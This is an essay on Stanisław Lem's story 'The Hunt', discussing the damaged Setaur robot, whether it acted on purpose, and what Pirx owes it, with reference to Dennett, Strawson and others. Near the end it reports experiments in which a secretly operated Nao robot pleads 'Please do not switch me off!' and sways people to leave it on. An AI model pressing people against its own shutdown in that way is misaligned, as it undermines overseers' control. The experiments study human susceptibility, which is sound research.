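# Stanisław Lem's "The Hunt": Pirx and the Damaged Mining Robot

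## The story, its author and how the robot became dangerous

"The Hunt" ("Polowanie", 1965) is a short story by the Polish science fiction writer Stanisław Lem. A meteorite damages the Setaur, a mining robot on the Moon, and the robot begins to fire its laser at anything that moves. Pirx, a spaceship pilot, joins the hunt and helps destroy the robot, then concludes that it had just saved his life.

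Whether Pirx is right depends on whether the robot has agency, which means acting for a purpose, based on how one understands the situation. An automatic door merely reacts when somebody walks up to it, while a porter who opens a door for a guest acts. If Pirx is right, what he owes the robot is a question of moral regard, which means treating a being as one that others can wrong, or owe something to, for its own sake. A mining company that repairs a robot only because a new one would cost more shows it no moral regard.

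The reader has to judge both matters on Pirx's evidence, because the story is told through what he perceives and thinks, a technique critics call focalisation. *The Uncanny Robots of Pilot Pirx* (Oramus, 2016) explains that the third-person narrator of these stories quotes or paraphrases Pirx's thoughts and seldom offers an opinion of his own, so nobody else confirms Pirx's impressions of a robot. In one story an old robot comes across as clumsy and ashamed of its weakness, and Oramus sees no way of telling how much of that is only Pirx's impression, which may be wrong. His impressions of the Setaur may be wrong in the same way.

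### Lem and his pilot

Lem (1921–2006) came from Lwów, then in Poland and now Lviv, Ukraine. The Nazi occupation interrupted his medical studies. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław*, Lem, who was Jewish, survived the occupation under false papers, working as a car mechanic and welder, while most of his family died in the Holocaust. He moved to Kraków in 1946 and later published more than two dozen science fiction titles, of which *Solaris* (1961) is the best known.

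The same entry places his best period in the dozen years after October 1956, when a political thaw loosened the rules for Polish writers. "The Hunt" appeared well within that period, in 1965, the same year as *The Cyberiad*, his comic tales of two robot inventors. A year earlier Lem had published *Summa technologiae*, a non-fiction survey of what future engineering might do to minds, bodies and societies. Jarzębski (1977), in *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary*, points to a passage in the *Summa* in which Lem asks what makes people certain that machines cannot think, and what else to call a machine's operations if they give the same results as thinking. Lem was therefore already working on the problem of machine minds when he wrote this story about a pilot hunting a damaged robot on the Moon.

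Pirx is the hero of ten stories, which follow him from cadet to commander. His work is seldom glamorous. In "Pirx's Tale", which appeared in the same year as "The Hunt", he commands a ship that hauls derelict rockets and other space junk back to Earth for a private owner. As Culture.pl retells it, several of the crew have mumps, the telegraphist is always drunk, and Pirx misses humanity's first contact with an alien ship because he lacks the crew and working equipment to make it.

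Jarzębski thinks Lem meant Pirx to be average, neither good nor evil and without special talent. Yet Pirx comes through tests that defeat specialists, sometimes whole teams of them. Jarzębski attributes these successes to chance. A seemingly meaningless association saves Pirx in one story, and naivety does in another. But Jarzębski also credits him with an extraordinary ability to grasp a whole problem intuitively, where a specialist follows a familiar approach. The two explanations are slightly at odds, because a man who wins by luck doesn't need insight. Both fit "The Hunt". Pirx guesses better than his companions how the Setaur will behave, and he survives because of something the robot does, either by chance or as a favour.

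### Publication and translation

The Kraków publisher Wydawnictwo Literackie published the story in 1965 as the title piece of a collection, *Polowanie*. A bookseller's description on AbeBooks says the book has 142 pages and five stories. Four were new: "The Hunt", two more Pirx stories ("The Accident" and "Pirx's Tale") and "Altruizine", from the *Cyberiad* series. SF Encyclopedia lists the same publisher and year. A Russian collection published in 1965 also took its title from the story.

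The Polish collection and the story have the same title, so later references can be misleading. For example, Culture.pl heads its summary of the space-junk story "Pirx's Tale (The Hunt, 1965)", where the brackets refer to the collection.

The first Polish volume devoted to Pirx, *Opowieści o pilocie Pirxie*, followed in 1968 and contained nine of the ten stories. Lem published the tenth, "Ananke", in a different collection in 1971, and it was added to the Pirx volume in the 1973 edition.

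Readers of English had to wait until 1977. Michael Kandel translated "The Hunt" for *Mortal Engines* (Seabury Press, New York), a selection he made himself, mostly from Lem's fairy tales about robots. The library record CAVAL's *Mortal engines* gives the order of the contents: eleven short fables, then "The Sanatorium of Dr. Vliperdius", then "The Hunt", and last "The Mask", a long story that a robot assassin narrates. American readers thus came to the Setaur by way of robot kings and electronic knights, two years before *Tales of Pirx the Pilot* (1979) introduced its hero properly. That volume left "The Hunt" out. The second English volume, *More Tales of Pirx the Pilot*, reprinted it in September 1982. (Oramus cites *More Tales* under 1983, but SF Encyclopedia and the trade press both have 1982.)

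### What reviewers and Lem thought of it

The American trade journal Kirkus Reviews reviewed the story twice, unfavorably both times. Kirkus Reviews (1977) called the Pirx piece in *Mortal Engines* "rather pedestrian" but described "The Mask" as "dazzling". Five years later, its review of *More Tales of Pirx the Pilot* called the three shorter stories in the book ironic but "somewhat thin on ideas", and described "The Hunt" as a close encounter with "a berserk mining robot" which Pirx survives.

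The summary stops before the ending, which contains the story's main idea, Pirx's suspicion that the robot saved him. Without that suspicion, the story is a fairly ordinary chase. But the reviewer was not asking for more philosophy. He or she made the opposite complaint about the two long stories in the same volume, calling them pedantic reflections on artificial intelligence and hardly fiction at all.

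Later readers have judged the story more kindly, though they don't place it among Lem's best. SF in Translation's *Mortal Engines by Stanislaw Lem* calls it a straightforward space adventure, but says it also raises the question of what a human life is worth compared with a mechanical one, and shows Pirx slowly becoming aware of this question.

In a note about the Pirx stories on his website, Lem.pl, Lem wrote that apart from two or three of them "I am not too happy about this book". He objected mainly to its form. Together the stories resemble a *Bildungsroman*, a novel about how a young person grows up, and Lem thought that such a novel needs "epic breath" and a broad social and historical background. Pirx, however, has no friends or relatives. Lem explained that he had planned only one or two stories, that the others came unexpectedly, and that by then he could not give Pirx a family.

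Lem still liked "Ananke", about the crash of a computer-controlled ship on Mars, and "Terminus", about an old repair robot on a ship with a terrible past. He did not name "The Hunt". His objection applies to the series more than to any single story, however, and Pirx's lack of relatives does little harm to a story about a lone hunt on the Moon. Kirkus Reviews had also singled out "Terminus", as the only story in the 1979 volume that foreshadowed the later Lem. The 1982 reviewer, however, thought "Ananke" talky and motionless.

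### The accident

A meteorite hits a storehouse on the Moon and destroys part of the Setaur's brain but leaves its body intact. Every danger in the story follows from that combination, because a damaged brain now controls working machinery.

Oramus (2006), in *Czy androidy marzą o pilocie Pirxie* ("Do Androids Dream of Pirx the Pilot"), describes the Setaur as a lunar mining machine more sophisticated than the repair robot in "Terminus". Its name is short for "Self-programming Electronic Ternary Automaton with Racemic memory".

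A "ternary" computer uses digits with three possible values, while an ordinary binary computer uses only 0 and 1. Six ternary digits can therefore distinguish 729 states, compared with 64 for six binary digits. A team at Moscow State University had built a working ternary computer, Setun, in the late 1950s.

"Racemic" is a term from chemistry. Many molecules exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right gloves, and a racemic substance contains equal amounts of both. Applied to memory, the word suggests storage in molecules instead of circuits. Such a memory is fictional, and the plot, as critics retell it, doesn't depend on how it would work.

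"Self-programming" matters more. An engineer who wrote a machine's whole program can at least try to work out what the machine will do with some of the lines missing. If the machine writes part of its own program, its behavior is much harder to predict, even before a meteorite destroys part of its brain.

The Setaur can keep working after the damage because its brain has redundancy, which is spare capacity that lets undamaged parts take over from damaged ones. Oramus compares this to the human brain, where different regions can sometimes carry out the same function. Designers give a robot this reserve so that it can cope with complicated and unpredictable situations, which makes sense for a machine working among lunar rocks. The undamaged part of the Setaur's brain keeps the robot running but does not restore its old behaviour. The Setaur now runs on what Oramus calls a deviant program that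 people cannot understand, and it attacks whatever moves.

The Setaur also talks, in chaotic sentences full of pseudo-scientific jargon. In the 2006 essay Oramus writes of the robot's "schizophrenia", in inverted commas, and in the later article of "a kind of robotal paranoia". The first label suits the garbled speech and the second suits the attacks. Neither is a diagnosis, but both assume that the Setaur has a mind that can go wrong. A more cautious description would be that the robot has lost some of its functions and no longer makes sense when it speaks, but its aim and motors still work. Nothing so far requires the robot to have agency, since a motion detector with a laser attached would also fire at whatever moves.

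### The hunt

The job of stopping the Setaur falls to a group of astronauts, Pirx among them, who are not specialists in mining robots and are on hand only because they are guests at a hotel on the Moon. In Penguin's summary of the current edition of *Mortal Engines*, a freighter pilot leads the manhunt, whereas Oramus describes Pirx as one of several hunters. Her account comes from a close reading of the text, while a publisher has reasons to promote the hero in a blurb.

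The hunters carry weapons, and the hunt will end in an exchange of fire, but the robot has most of the advantages. It is much stronger than a person and has large reserves of energy, so waiting for it to run down is a poor option. Its laser is a greater danger, because the beam gives no warning before it arrives and the Moon has no air to weaken it. The damage also makes the Setaur attack movement, and the hunters have to move to get near it.

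In Oramus's account, the party curses the spare capacity that makes the robot so hard to outwit. The complaint is fair, because a simpler machine would probably have stopped working when the meteorite struck. This robot lost the part of its brain that made it useful, but enough remains to make it a competent opponent.

Pirx's companions see a broken machine behaving absurdly. Only Pirx looks for some logic in what it does, by putting himself in the robot's position. In other stories, the same habit lets him solve problems that have defeated professors of cybernetics. Its obvious weakness is that he might learn only about himself, since he has a healthy human brain and the Setaur has a damaged electronic one.

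But Pirx needs to predict what the robot will do, and he can't do that from his companions' view of it. He asks himself what he would do if he were the Setaur. The answer alarms him because "he was certain that he – in his place – would attack". He goes into the last encounter expecting the robot to do the same.

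## Did the Setaur act on purpose?

Pirx predicts the Setaur's behavior by a method closely related to one that the American philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance. Dennett argued for decades about what the success of this method proves. His work helps explain why Pirx's prediction before the final encounter deserves more trust than his conclusion after it.

### Pirx's method and the intentional stance

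Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Taking the physical stance means predicting from its materials and the laws of physics, as an engineer does to calculate whether a beam will bend. Taking the design stance means assuming that it will work as its makers intended. A person who sets an alarm clock expects it to ring at the set time, whatever is inside it. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it can detect, and then expects it to do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

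Dennett often used the example of a chess computer. A player who assumes that the computer is trying to win can often predict its reply, especially when the position allows only one good move. The player can do this even though no opponent can follow the computer's electrical states during a game and few know its program.

The hunters can't take the physical stance towards the Setaur, because nobody can examine the inside of a robot while it is shooting at people. The design stance fails too, since the meteorite destroyed part of the brain and the robot wrote some of its own program. That leaves the intentional stance, which assumes rationality. Dennett warns that this stance becomes unreliable when a system breaks down, and the predictor then has to examine the wiring instead. By that standard, Pirx's companions are sensible to regard the robot's behavior as absurd. Pirx is betting that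 its redundancy has preserved enough rationality to make it predictable.

Pirx also differs from Dennett in asking what he himself would do in the robot's position, rather than what a rational agent ought to do. Philosophers call this simulation, in which a person uses his own mind as a model of another and attributes the result to the other. Simulation is quick and requires no theory of robots, but it can lead a person to attribute his own fears and habits to another that doesn't share them.

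### What a correct guess proves

Dennett holds that a system really does have beliefs and aims if people can reliably predict its behavior from the intentional stance, and that there is no further fact to discover about whether it has them. He added the condition that the stance must help people predict something they couldn't predict without it. Someone could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to, but anybody can predict that without the supposition, so the prediction's success doesn't show that the lectern wants anything.

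Other philosophers think useful predictions prove less than Dennett believed. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. An observer could predict its answers by treating it as intelligent, but the machine would only be looking them up, and Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster. He argued that whether a machine is intelligent depends on how it produces its answers as well as on the answers themselves.

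Lem had already written a novel in which someone predicts events without understanding them. In *The Investigation* (1959), corpses vanish from English graveyards, and a statistician who leaves purposes out of his analysis correctly predicts where and when it will happen again, though he cannot say why. A policeman looks for a culprit with a motive and produces only absurd guesses. Jarzębski compares such events to "black boxes", whose output people may be able to predict without ever learning how they work.

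Pirx correctly predicts that the Setaur will attack, but this is weak evidence that it acts on purpose, because a hunter who knew only that the robot fires at whatever moves would have predicted the same thing. To show that the Setaur has aims, the story needs an event in which a robot with aims would behave differently from one that simply fires at movement. The final encounter may be such an event.

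### The final encounter

Pirx comes face to face with the Setaur. He is armed but doesn't shoot, because the robot is faster than he is. Then a laser beam from another hunting team's vehicle hits the rock beside him.

The Setaur fires at the vehicle and destroys it. It could now turn on Pirx, but it hesitates, and Pirx shoots it. He learns only afterwards that the other team had mistaken him for the robot.

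During the pause Pirx goes back to his old method. Before the encounter he had wanted to know only what the Setaur would do, but now he also wants to know what it is thinking, which is harder to check. In the passage that Oramus quotes, he finds the robot's uncertainty "so uncannily familiar, so human" that it brings a lump to his throat, and he asks himself, "What would I do in his place, what would I think?"

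The Setaur saved Pirx's life by destroying the vehicle, which protected him from a second shot. That doesn't prove the robot meant to save him, and its intent is disputed. In a footnote to her 2006 essay, Oramus says that it "probably" acted intentionally, but she doesn't specify what it intended. An explanation has to account for both the robot's choice of target and its pause.

### Four explanations

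In a 1983 article on animal behavior, Dennett asked how much mind a vervet monkey needs to give an alarm call. On what he called the killjoy interpretation, the sight of a leopard makes the monkey anxious and the anxiety makes it shriek. On richer interpretations, it wants the other monkeys to run for the trees, or wants them to believe that a leopard is near. Dennett recommended taking the richer interpretations seriously and looking for situations in which the monkey would behave differently if they were true. The Setaur's last actions allow a similar range of interpretations, from a reflex to gratitude.

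A simple reflex triggered by movement would explain why the Setaur destroyed the vehicle, if the vehicle was moving and Pirx was standing still. It would also explain the pause, because with the vehicle gone, nothing would be moving. The robot would stop firing, and Pirx would mistake its lack of a target for doubt.

The beam that hit the rock complicates this explanation. A laser powerful enough to serve as a weapon would probably have thrown off chips and dust, creating movement near Pirx too, so a simple motion detector would not have favored the vehicle. Pirx also had to move to shoot. If he raised his weapon during the pause, the robot, whose speed had deterred him a moment earlier, should have reacted. The reflex explanation still works if he already had the weapon trained on the robot and moved only a finger. An exact record of who moved and when would help greatly to settle the question.

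The Setaur may have acted in self-defense. The vehicle had fired and Pirx had not, so a robot defending itself against the nearest source of fire would have shot at the vehicle first. Self-defense would also fit the pause, because an armed man who hasn't fired is a less obvious danger. This explanation suits Pirx's general view of the robot. According to the 2006 Oramus essay, he thinks the Setaur's madness follows the logic of a hounded man.

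The beam landed beside Pirx, so if the Setaur fired in self-defense, it must have treated a shot at him as a shot at itself. That is easy to believe if the two were close together, and harder if they were not. Self-defense also explains little of what the Setaur did earlier, when it fired at things merely because they moved. If we knew that it had ever spared an armed hunter who moved but did not shoot, self-defense would look much more likely than a reflex.

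Even then, the robot might not have agency. Some warships carry guns that automatically detect and fire at incoming missiles, and few people would say that the guns fear for the ship. A robot defending itself as an agent would also adjust to what it learned, for example by holding its fire once it had evidence that a shot was an accident.

**Mistaking Pirx for an ally.** Pirx and Jarzębski, whose essay Oramus summarizes, both think the Setaur did more than defend itself. On their reading, it noticed that Pirx was also under attack and took him for an ally. It destroyed the common enemy, then hesitated when only Pirx remained. Jarzębski thinks this hesitation got it killed.

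The inference would have been reasonable. The other team really was shooting at Pirx, though by mistake, so the Setaur would have been wrong only about why. This reading explains why the Setaur fired at the vehicle and left Pirx alone. It also explains why the pause looked like uncertainty, since sharing one enemy with Pirx was only weak evidence that he was a friend.

However, this reading would require a damaged brain to work out whom the beam was meant for and to have some notion of sides, though until then the Setaur had apparently treated everything that moved alike. It is also unclear why the robot hesitated after firing if it had already accepted Pirx as an ally. The sequence makes better sense if the robot destroyed the vehicle to protect itself, saving Pirx incidentally, and then hesitated because it had only just begun to wonder about him.

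The Setaur's next action would have helped settle whether it had acted on purpose. It might have turned away from Pirx, moved to his side, or fired at him after all. Pirx shot first, so nobody can know what it would have done.

**Gratitude.** According to the publisher's cover copy for *More Tales of Pirx the Pilot*, one robot in the book "comes to grief by developing a human trait: gratitude". The copy doesn't name the robot, but the Setaur is the obvious candidate, since it spares Pirx, who then shoots and destroys it. On this account, the robot spared Pirx because he had refrained from shooting.

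However, the philosopher Fred Berger argued in 1975 that people owe gratitude for benevolence, not simply for benefits. A driver who brakes to protect his own paintwork benefits the pedestrian but isn't being kind to him. Pirx held his fire because he expected to lose. The Setaur could have mistaken this for mercy, but only if it had a belief about Pirx's motives as well as his situation. Gratitude would explain why the robot protected him, but not why it seemed unsure of him a moment later. The evidence for gratitude would be clearer if a hunter spared the Setaur, no third party opened fire, and the robot then spared the hunter.

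Publishers' descriptions are poor evidence in any case. Penguin advertises the same story as a hunt for "a robot gone berserk", which suggests no feelings of obligation.

A film comparison in Oramus's 2006 essay has a similar weakness. She likens the Setaur to Roy, the leader of the fugitive androids in *Blade Runner* (1982), who, while dying, saves the life of the man hunting him. She attributes Roy's act to empathy and a longing to be human. But Roy knows that the man he rescues is his hunter. If Pirx and Jarzębski are right, the Setaur spared Pirx because it did not know that Pirx was hunting it.

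Gratitude is the weakest of the four explanations, and a pure reflex is hard to reconcile with Pirx's shot. The choice between self-defense and a mistaken alliance is less clear. A mistaken alliance explains more of what happened, but self-defense requires fewer assumptions. Either could involve agency, so the Setaur may have acted on purpose without meaning to save Pirx.

### Pirx as the only witness

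A skeptic can object that the facts in this account, such as the robot's "hesitation," are partly Pirx's interpretation. A camera would have recorded only that the robot destroyed a vehicle and did not fire again before Pirx shot it. Perhaps its laser was recharging, or its damaged brain was slow to find another target.

Pirx may be especially prone to this kind of error, because he looks for himself in the robot and then finds something human there. Oramus recalls Freud's remark that people project their thoughts and feelings onto dolls and come to believe that the silent doll understands them. She also discusses J. G. Ballard's 1976 story "The Smile", in which the narrator marries a mannequin and becomes convinced that she is unfaithful. He interprets every detail of her appearance, and readers gradually realize that they can't trust him.

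Lem had similar doubts. In a passage from *His Master's Voice* (1968) that Jarzębski quotes, a mathematician concludes that when we try to imagine what other people feel, "we can only imagine ourselves", and even that only vaguely. Pirx is trying to do the same with a machine.

Lem could have settled whether the Setaur acted on purpose by showing its thoughts. He did this for the hunted machine in another story, also called "The Hunt", which was rediscovered only recently. According to the Przekrój magazine article *A Typescript Found in a Folder*, that story follows the hunt from the point of view of an intelligent machine whose purpose is to die dramatically, like a gladiator, after as long a struggle as possible. The Pirx story shows only what Pirx can see as an armed hunter, so readers have to guess whether the Setaur has a mind.

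The best reply to the skeptic is that in several stories Pirx judges robots by human standards, against the advice of engineers, and turns out to be right. Oramus concludes that he thereby proves that the robots have "some pre-human personality". Oramus has a point. A pilot who badly misjudges an armed robot is likely to die, whereas the narrator of "The Smile" never makes a prediction that could fail. Pirx's repeated success suggests that his judgments reflect something real about the machines and not only about himself.

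But "proves" is too strong, since a good prediction can have a simpler explanation. Pirx's success also mainly supports his guess that the Setaur would attack, which he made in advance and which events could have shown to be wrong. He decided that the robot took him for an ally only after the shooting had started. He never tested that explanation, and his record of good predictions supports it only indirectly.

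### Lem on machine minds

Some skeptics would go further and say that no machine could act on purpose, however it behaved, because it contains only circuits. Lem had thought about this objection for years before he wrote "The Hunt", and he drew much of his thinking from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Between an Animal and a Machine*, Majewski (2018) describes how the young Lem learned English by working through the American mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* with a dictionary.

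Cybernetics grew largely out of wartime work on calculating trajectories. Wiener and his colleagues noticed that the same mathematics could describe some processes in both calculating machines and human nerves, particularly feedback, in which a system uses the results of one action to correct the next. Majewski mentions the movement disorders of Parkinson's disease as an example. If a machine and a nervous system can go wrong in the same way, a damaged robot can be called ill in more than a figurative sense.

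In a 1943 paper, Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow used feedback to explain purpose. They counted a torpedo that steers towards its target as purposeful because it keeps correcting its course according to its remaining distance from the target. By that definition, the Setaur acts on purpose whenever it aims. But the definition is too broad to settle the question about Pirx, because a torpedo can be purposeful in this sense without distinguishing friends from enemies.

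The Homeostat, which the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built in 1948, is closer to the Setaur's case. Majewski calls it the first practical success of cybernetics. It imitated the way a living body keeps itself in balance. It had four linked units, each with a moving magnet. When a magnet swung too far, a switch changed that unit's connections at random, and kept changing them until the whole machine settled down. When Ashby reversed some of the wiring, the machine could find a new balance, and it looked determined to recover even though it was only trying connections at random. The undamaged part of the Setaur's brain might have taken over in much the same way, without knowing what it was doing.

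Lem did not conclude that machines are therefore mindless. In the *Summa technologiae* he judged a machine's operations by their results, and pointed out that people use their own brains without knowing how they work, so ignorance of the mechanism doesn't count against machines in particular. He did not think that knowing the mechanism would settle whether a machine has a mind, either. In one of his stories, a Professor Corcoran keeps artificial people in boxes and feeds them experiences of a world that does not exist. An outsider would find only electric currents in the boxes. As Jarzębski explains, the person who exists in those currents believes he is human, and no reader can rule out being in such a box.

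This refutes the claim that circuits can't have purposes, but it doesn't show that the Setaur had any. By Lem's standard, the evidence is mixed. The robot's last shot and the pause after it resemble the result of thinking, but its chaotic speech does not. The shot and the pause also lasted only a moment, and only Pirx was in a position to interpret them.

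## What Pirx owes the robot he destroyed

While Pirx is still facing the Setaur, its hesitation brings a lump to his throat. In Oramus's reading, Pirx is later ashamed of having killed "somebody so handicapped".

Pirx's shame is harder to explain than the lump in his throat. Soldiers sometimes pity an enemy without thinking they have wronged him, but a man who feels ashamed thinks he has done something unworthy. As Oramus words it, Pirx is ashamed because of the robot's disability. Pirx also believes the robot saved his life, and he sees something human in it. Any of these might be a reason for moral regard. Oramus draws another from the Pirx stories as a whole, which is that people show their character in how they treat robots.

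### A debt for being saved

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson tied gratitude to goodwill in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), as Berger later did. If the Setaur destroyed the vehicle only to protect itself, Pirx was simply lucky and owes it no thanks.

The case is less simple if the robot took Pirx for an ally. Suppose a man pulls a burglar out of a river, mistaking him for a neighbor, when the burglar was on his way to rob the man's house. The burglar has still received real kindness. Pirx would be in the burglar's position, and he shot his rescuer while it was still working out who he was. This would explain his shame rather well, since he benefited from a mistake he had no time to correct.

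The robot also saved Pirx by firing on his own side, because the vehicle belonged to another team of hunters. Most people would find it hard to thank a rescuer who had just fired on their colleagues, even if those colleagues had fired first and at the wrong target. Pirx learned only later why the other team had shot at him, so he could not have known how much he owed the robot when he shot it. His shot was therefore not ungrateful, though he may well be sorry about it now.

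### The human-looking pause

Pirx can feel for the robot without explaining the rescue, because he recognizes himself in its uncertainty. The familiarity strikes him as uncanny, and Oramus connects the Pirx stories with Sigmund Freud's essay "The Uncanny". Freud noticed that the German word *heimlich* can mean familiar or hidden, and that in the second sense it coincides with its opposite, *unheimlich*, or uncanny. Lifelike dolls are uncanny because they blur the line between the living and the dead, and they usually frighten people. Pirx, though, feels pity when he unexpectedly finds something familiar in the robot.

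Likeness to humans is a reason for moral regard only if it goes beyond appearance. A wax figure looks far more human than a mining robot, but nobody owes it anything. It would matter if the Setaur really was unsure, and if it could suffer or had something to lose. Pirx has no direct evidence of that, only the pause and his reaction to it. The strength of that evidence depends on how easily a robot without a mind can produce the same reaction.

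In an experiment reported in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes planning a week's activities and playing a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot chatted about itself with about half the participants, and said it had once eaten a pizza as big as it was. With the others, it kept to the task and only confirmed their answers. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled the robot, choosing its replies from a script.

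At the end, a voice over the loudspeakers told the participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot then objected, saying "Please do not switch me off!" and that it was scared. Thirteen of these people left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Those who did switch it off hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds after an objection and 4.7 seconds without one.

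The chatty manner made no significant difference to whether people switched the robot off. It did affect how long they waited, but in the opposite direction to the one the researchers had predicted. People took 14.4 seconds to switch off an objecting robot that had been businesslike until then, and only 6.2 seconds if it had been chatty. Horstmann and colleagues think that the sudden outburst clashed with the impression people had already formed, and that they needed time to make sense of it. (Waiting times in the businesslike group varied so much that a few very slow participants may account for a good part of the average.)

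Pirx was in a similar position. Throughout the hunt the Setaur had behaved like a machine that shoots at things, and then it suddenly paused and seemed to have doubts. The contrast alone might explain why the pause affected him so strongly.

The researchers asked the 14 people who had left the robot on why they did so. Eight felt sorry for it, and six didn't want to act against its will. Nao was following a script under a hidden operator's control and had no fears or will in the matter.

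A later study, *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024), found a similar rate of refusal. The researchers told 106 students in Hungary to turn off a Nao robot after finishing a task with it. When the students were about to do so, the robot asked them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirty-five of them (33%) left it on, although this figure includes people who couldn't decide and asked the experimenter what to do. Every participant heard the plea, so the study doesn't test the contrast with a silent robot. It also found that the more tension the plea caused, the more likely people were to leave the robot on. Pirx was presumably much more tense than these students, since he was facing an armed robot on the Moon.

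A robot doesn't need to speak to have this effect. *It was Tragic* (2025) reports that people who turned off a robot interpreted its standard shutdown movement in strongly negative, social terms.

Pirx's sympathy is therefore poor evidence that the Setaur had a mind. Sympathy is evidence of a mind only to the extent that people are less likely to feel it for something without one, and people pitied Nao even though it had no mind. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* quotes the robotics researcher Christoph Bartneck, who warned against being fooled by science fiction and wrote that "the robots of today do not care". But he was talking about the real robots of his time, and the fictional Setaur has a much more elaborate brain.

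Another difference favors Pirx. Nao's plea was scripted to sound frightened, but presumably nobody designed a mining robot to hesitate in a touching way. The experiments give Pirx a reason to distrust the lump in his throat, but they don't explain the Setaur's pause, which has no known cause and could have been real doubt.

### Blame, guilt and gratitude

The Setaur did not choose to become dangerous. That innocence alone doesn't mean anybody owes it anything, since a landslide is innocent too. It matters only if the robot is the kind of being that people can wrong. Przekrój's *How Did We Discover Stanisław Lem’s Unpublished Short Story* describes the machines in both of Lem's hunting stories as sentient, but that is the point in dispute. If the Setaur was sentient, nobody can justify destroying it by saying it deserved to be destroyed, because it was innocent.

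Strawson's essay is mainly about how people respond to those who harm them. He calls resentment, gratitude and forgiveness "reactive attitudes" because they are reactions to the good or ill will that others show us. Some excuses, such as "He didn't know" or "They left him no alternative", make it inappropriate to resent a particular act, but we still treat the person as responsible. Other excuses, including Strawson's examples "He's only a child" and "He's a hopeless schizophrenic", change how we see the person altogether. We then tend to stop resenting them and adopt what Strawson calls the objective attitude, seeing them as somebody to manage, treat or avoid.

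The Setaur's brain is damaged, which makes it an obvious candidate for the objective attitude. Pirx can take that attitude and still feel fear, pity, and even some kinds of love, so it is consistent with the lump in his throat. He can also fight the robot, though he can't quarrel with it. But the attitude rules out gratitude as well as resentment. If the robot is too deranged for Pirx to blame it for shooting at people, it also seems too deranged to thank for shooting at a vehicle.

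Guilt doesn't raise the same difficulty. Strawson groups guilt and remorse with the demands people make on themselves on behalf of others, and those others need not be responsible for anything. A father who drops his baby feels guilty, although nobody could blame a baby for its behavior. So Pirx can excuse everything the Setaur did and still feel guilty about killing it, if its interests counted. Strawson writes only about human beings and doesn't say whether a robot's interests count.

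Pirx may be able to feel grateful as well without inconsistency, because Strawson allows some mixing of the two attitudes. Strawson says that they conflict deeply but are "not altogether exclusive", even in the same situation, and that parents must combine them because a small child is only gradually becoming a responsible person. He also says that abnormality may rule out ordinary relationships in only some respects. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett tried to work out how far the attitudes are incompatible, and why, but by his own account he failed, and Strawson declined to take the problem further. So Pirx breaks no clear rule if he thinks that a mostly deranged robot had one lucid moment and meant well in it.

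Pirx might instead argue that the Setaur was mistaken rather than mad. If it believed that everything that moved was attacking it, its excuse would be ignorance, and ignorance doesn't rule out gratitude. But the robot would have held that belief only because a meteorite had wrecked part of its brain, and Strawson treats people whose picture of the world is an "insane delusion" as outside ordinary moral relationships. Pirx is better off relying on the lucid moment, though a single shot and a short pause are weak evidence for it.

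### The case for the hunters

The hunters could accept all of this and still shoot. The Setaur fired at whatever moved, and its speech was so garbled that there was little hope of negotiating with it. By the time Pirx fired, the Setaur had also shown that it could destroy a vehicle.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is permissible to kill innocent people who endanger others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined somebody throwing an innocent man down a well. The man will survive the fall but crush the person at the bottom, unless that person disintegrates him first with a ray gun. Judith Jarvis Thomson later argued that the person at the bottom may fire, while Michael Otsuka argued that he may not. If Thomson is right, innocence wouldn't protect the Setaur any more than it protects the falling man.

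Unlike the person in the well, who can't get out of the way, the hunters went looking for the robot, so their case depends on whether they could have left it alone. If people could safely have stayed out of range until an engineer found a way to shut it down, destroying it would have been merely convenient. Oramus mentions no such option, and the robot's energy reserves made it unlikely to run down soon. She doesn't mention any deaths before the hunt either, so the hunters have to justify destroying the robot by the harm it could do.

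The timing of Pirx's shot is harder to defend, because the robot had stopped firing. The pause was the first sign that it might spare somebody. But Pirx knew that it was faster than he was, and that he would probably not get another chance if it started again. He could have learned more about its intentions only by risking his life, and perhaps the lives of the other hunters. Few people would say that he had a duty to take that risk for a machine that might not have had a mind. Given what he knew, the shot was justified, even if the robot meant him no harm.

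Pirx's remorse still makes sense. In his 1976 paper "Moral Luck", Bernard Williams described a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any bystander, and we would think less of him if he didn't. Williams called this feeling agent-regret, and it doesn't imply that the driver did anything wrong. Unlike the driver, Pirx acted on purpose when he fired, but he too can be sorry about what he did without believing he should have acted differently.

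The other team of hunters, who mistook Pirx for the robot, is a closer comparison. If their beam had killed him, they would have had a decent excuse, but they would still have owed people an honest account of how he died. If the Setaur had a mind, Pirx owes it a similar account, including an admission that it may have spared him.

### Robots as a test of character

Oramus's argument about character doesn't require the Setaur to have a mind. In another story, Pirx believes the best way to judge a man's morals is to watch how he treats robots. Oramus links this idea to E. T. A. Hoffmann's tale "The Sandman", in which a man falls in love with a doll and treats her kindly or cruelly depending on his mood. His treatment of the doll shows his character even though she feels nothing.

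Immanuel Kant made a similar argument about animals in his lectures on ethics. He thought a man who has his dog shot once it is too old to work does the dog no wrong, but damages his own humanity. One of the participants who left Nao on gave this kind of reason, writing that a good human doesn't want to make anything or anyone afraid.

People's actions towards robots, however, probably reveal little about their character. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bartneck and others repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience studies with a robot as the victim. Milgram had told participants to give a student increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake, and 40% went up to the maximum in the version used for comparison. Every participant gave the robot the maximum shock, so the act can't separate kind people from cruel ones. Their feelings might be more revealing, since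 participants showed compassion for the robot and discomfort while shocking it.

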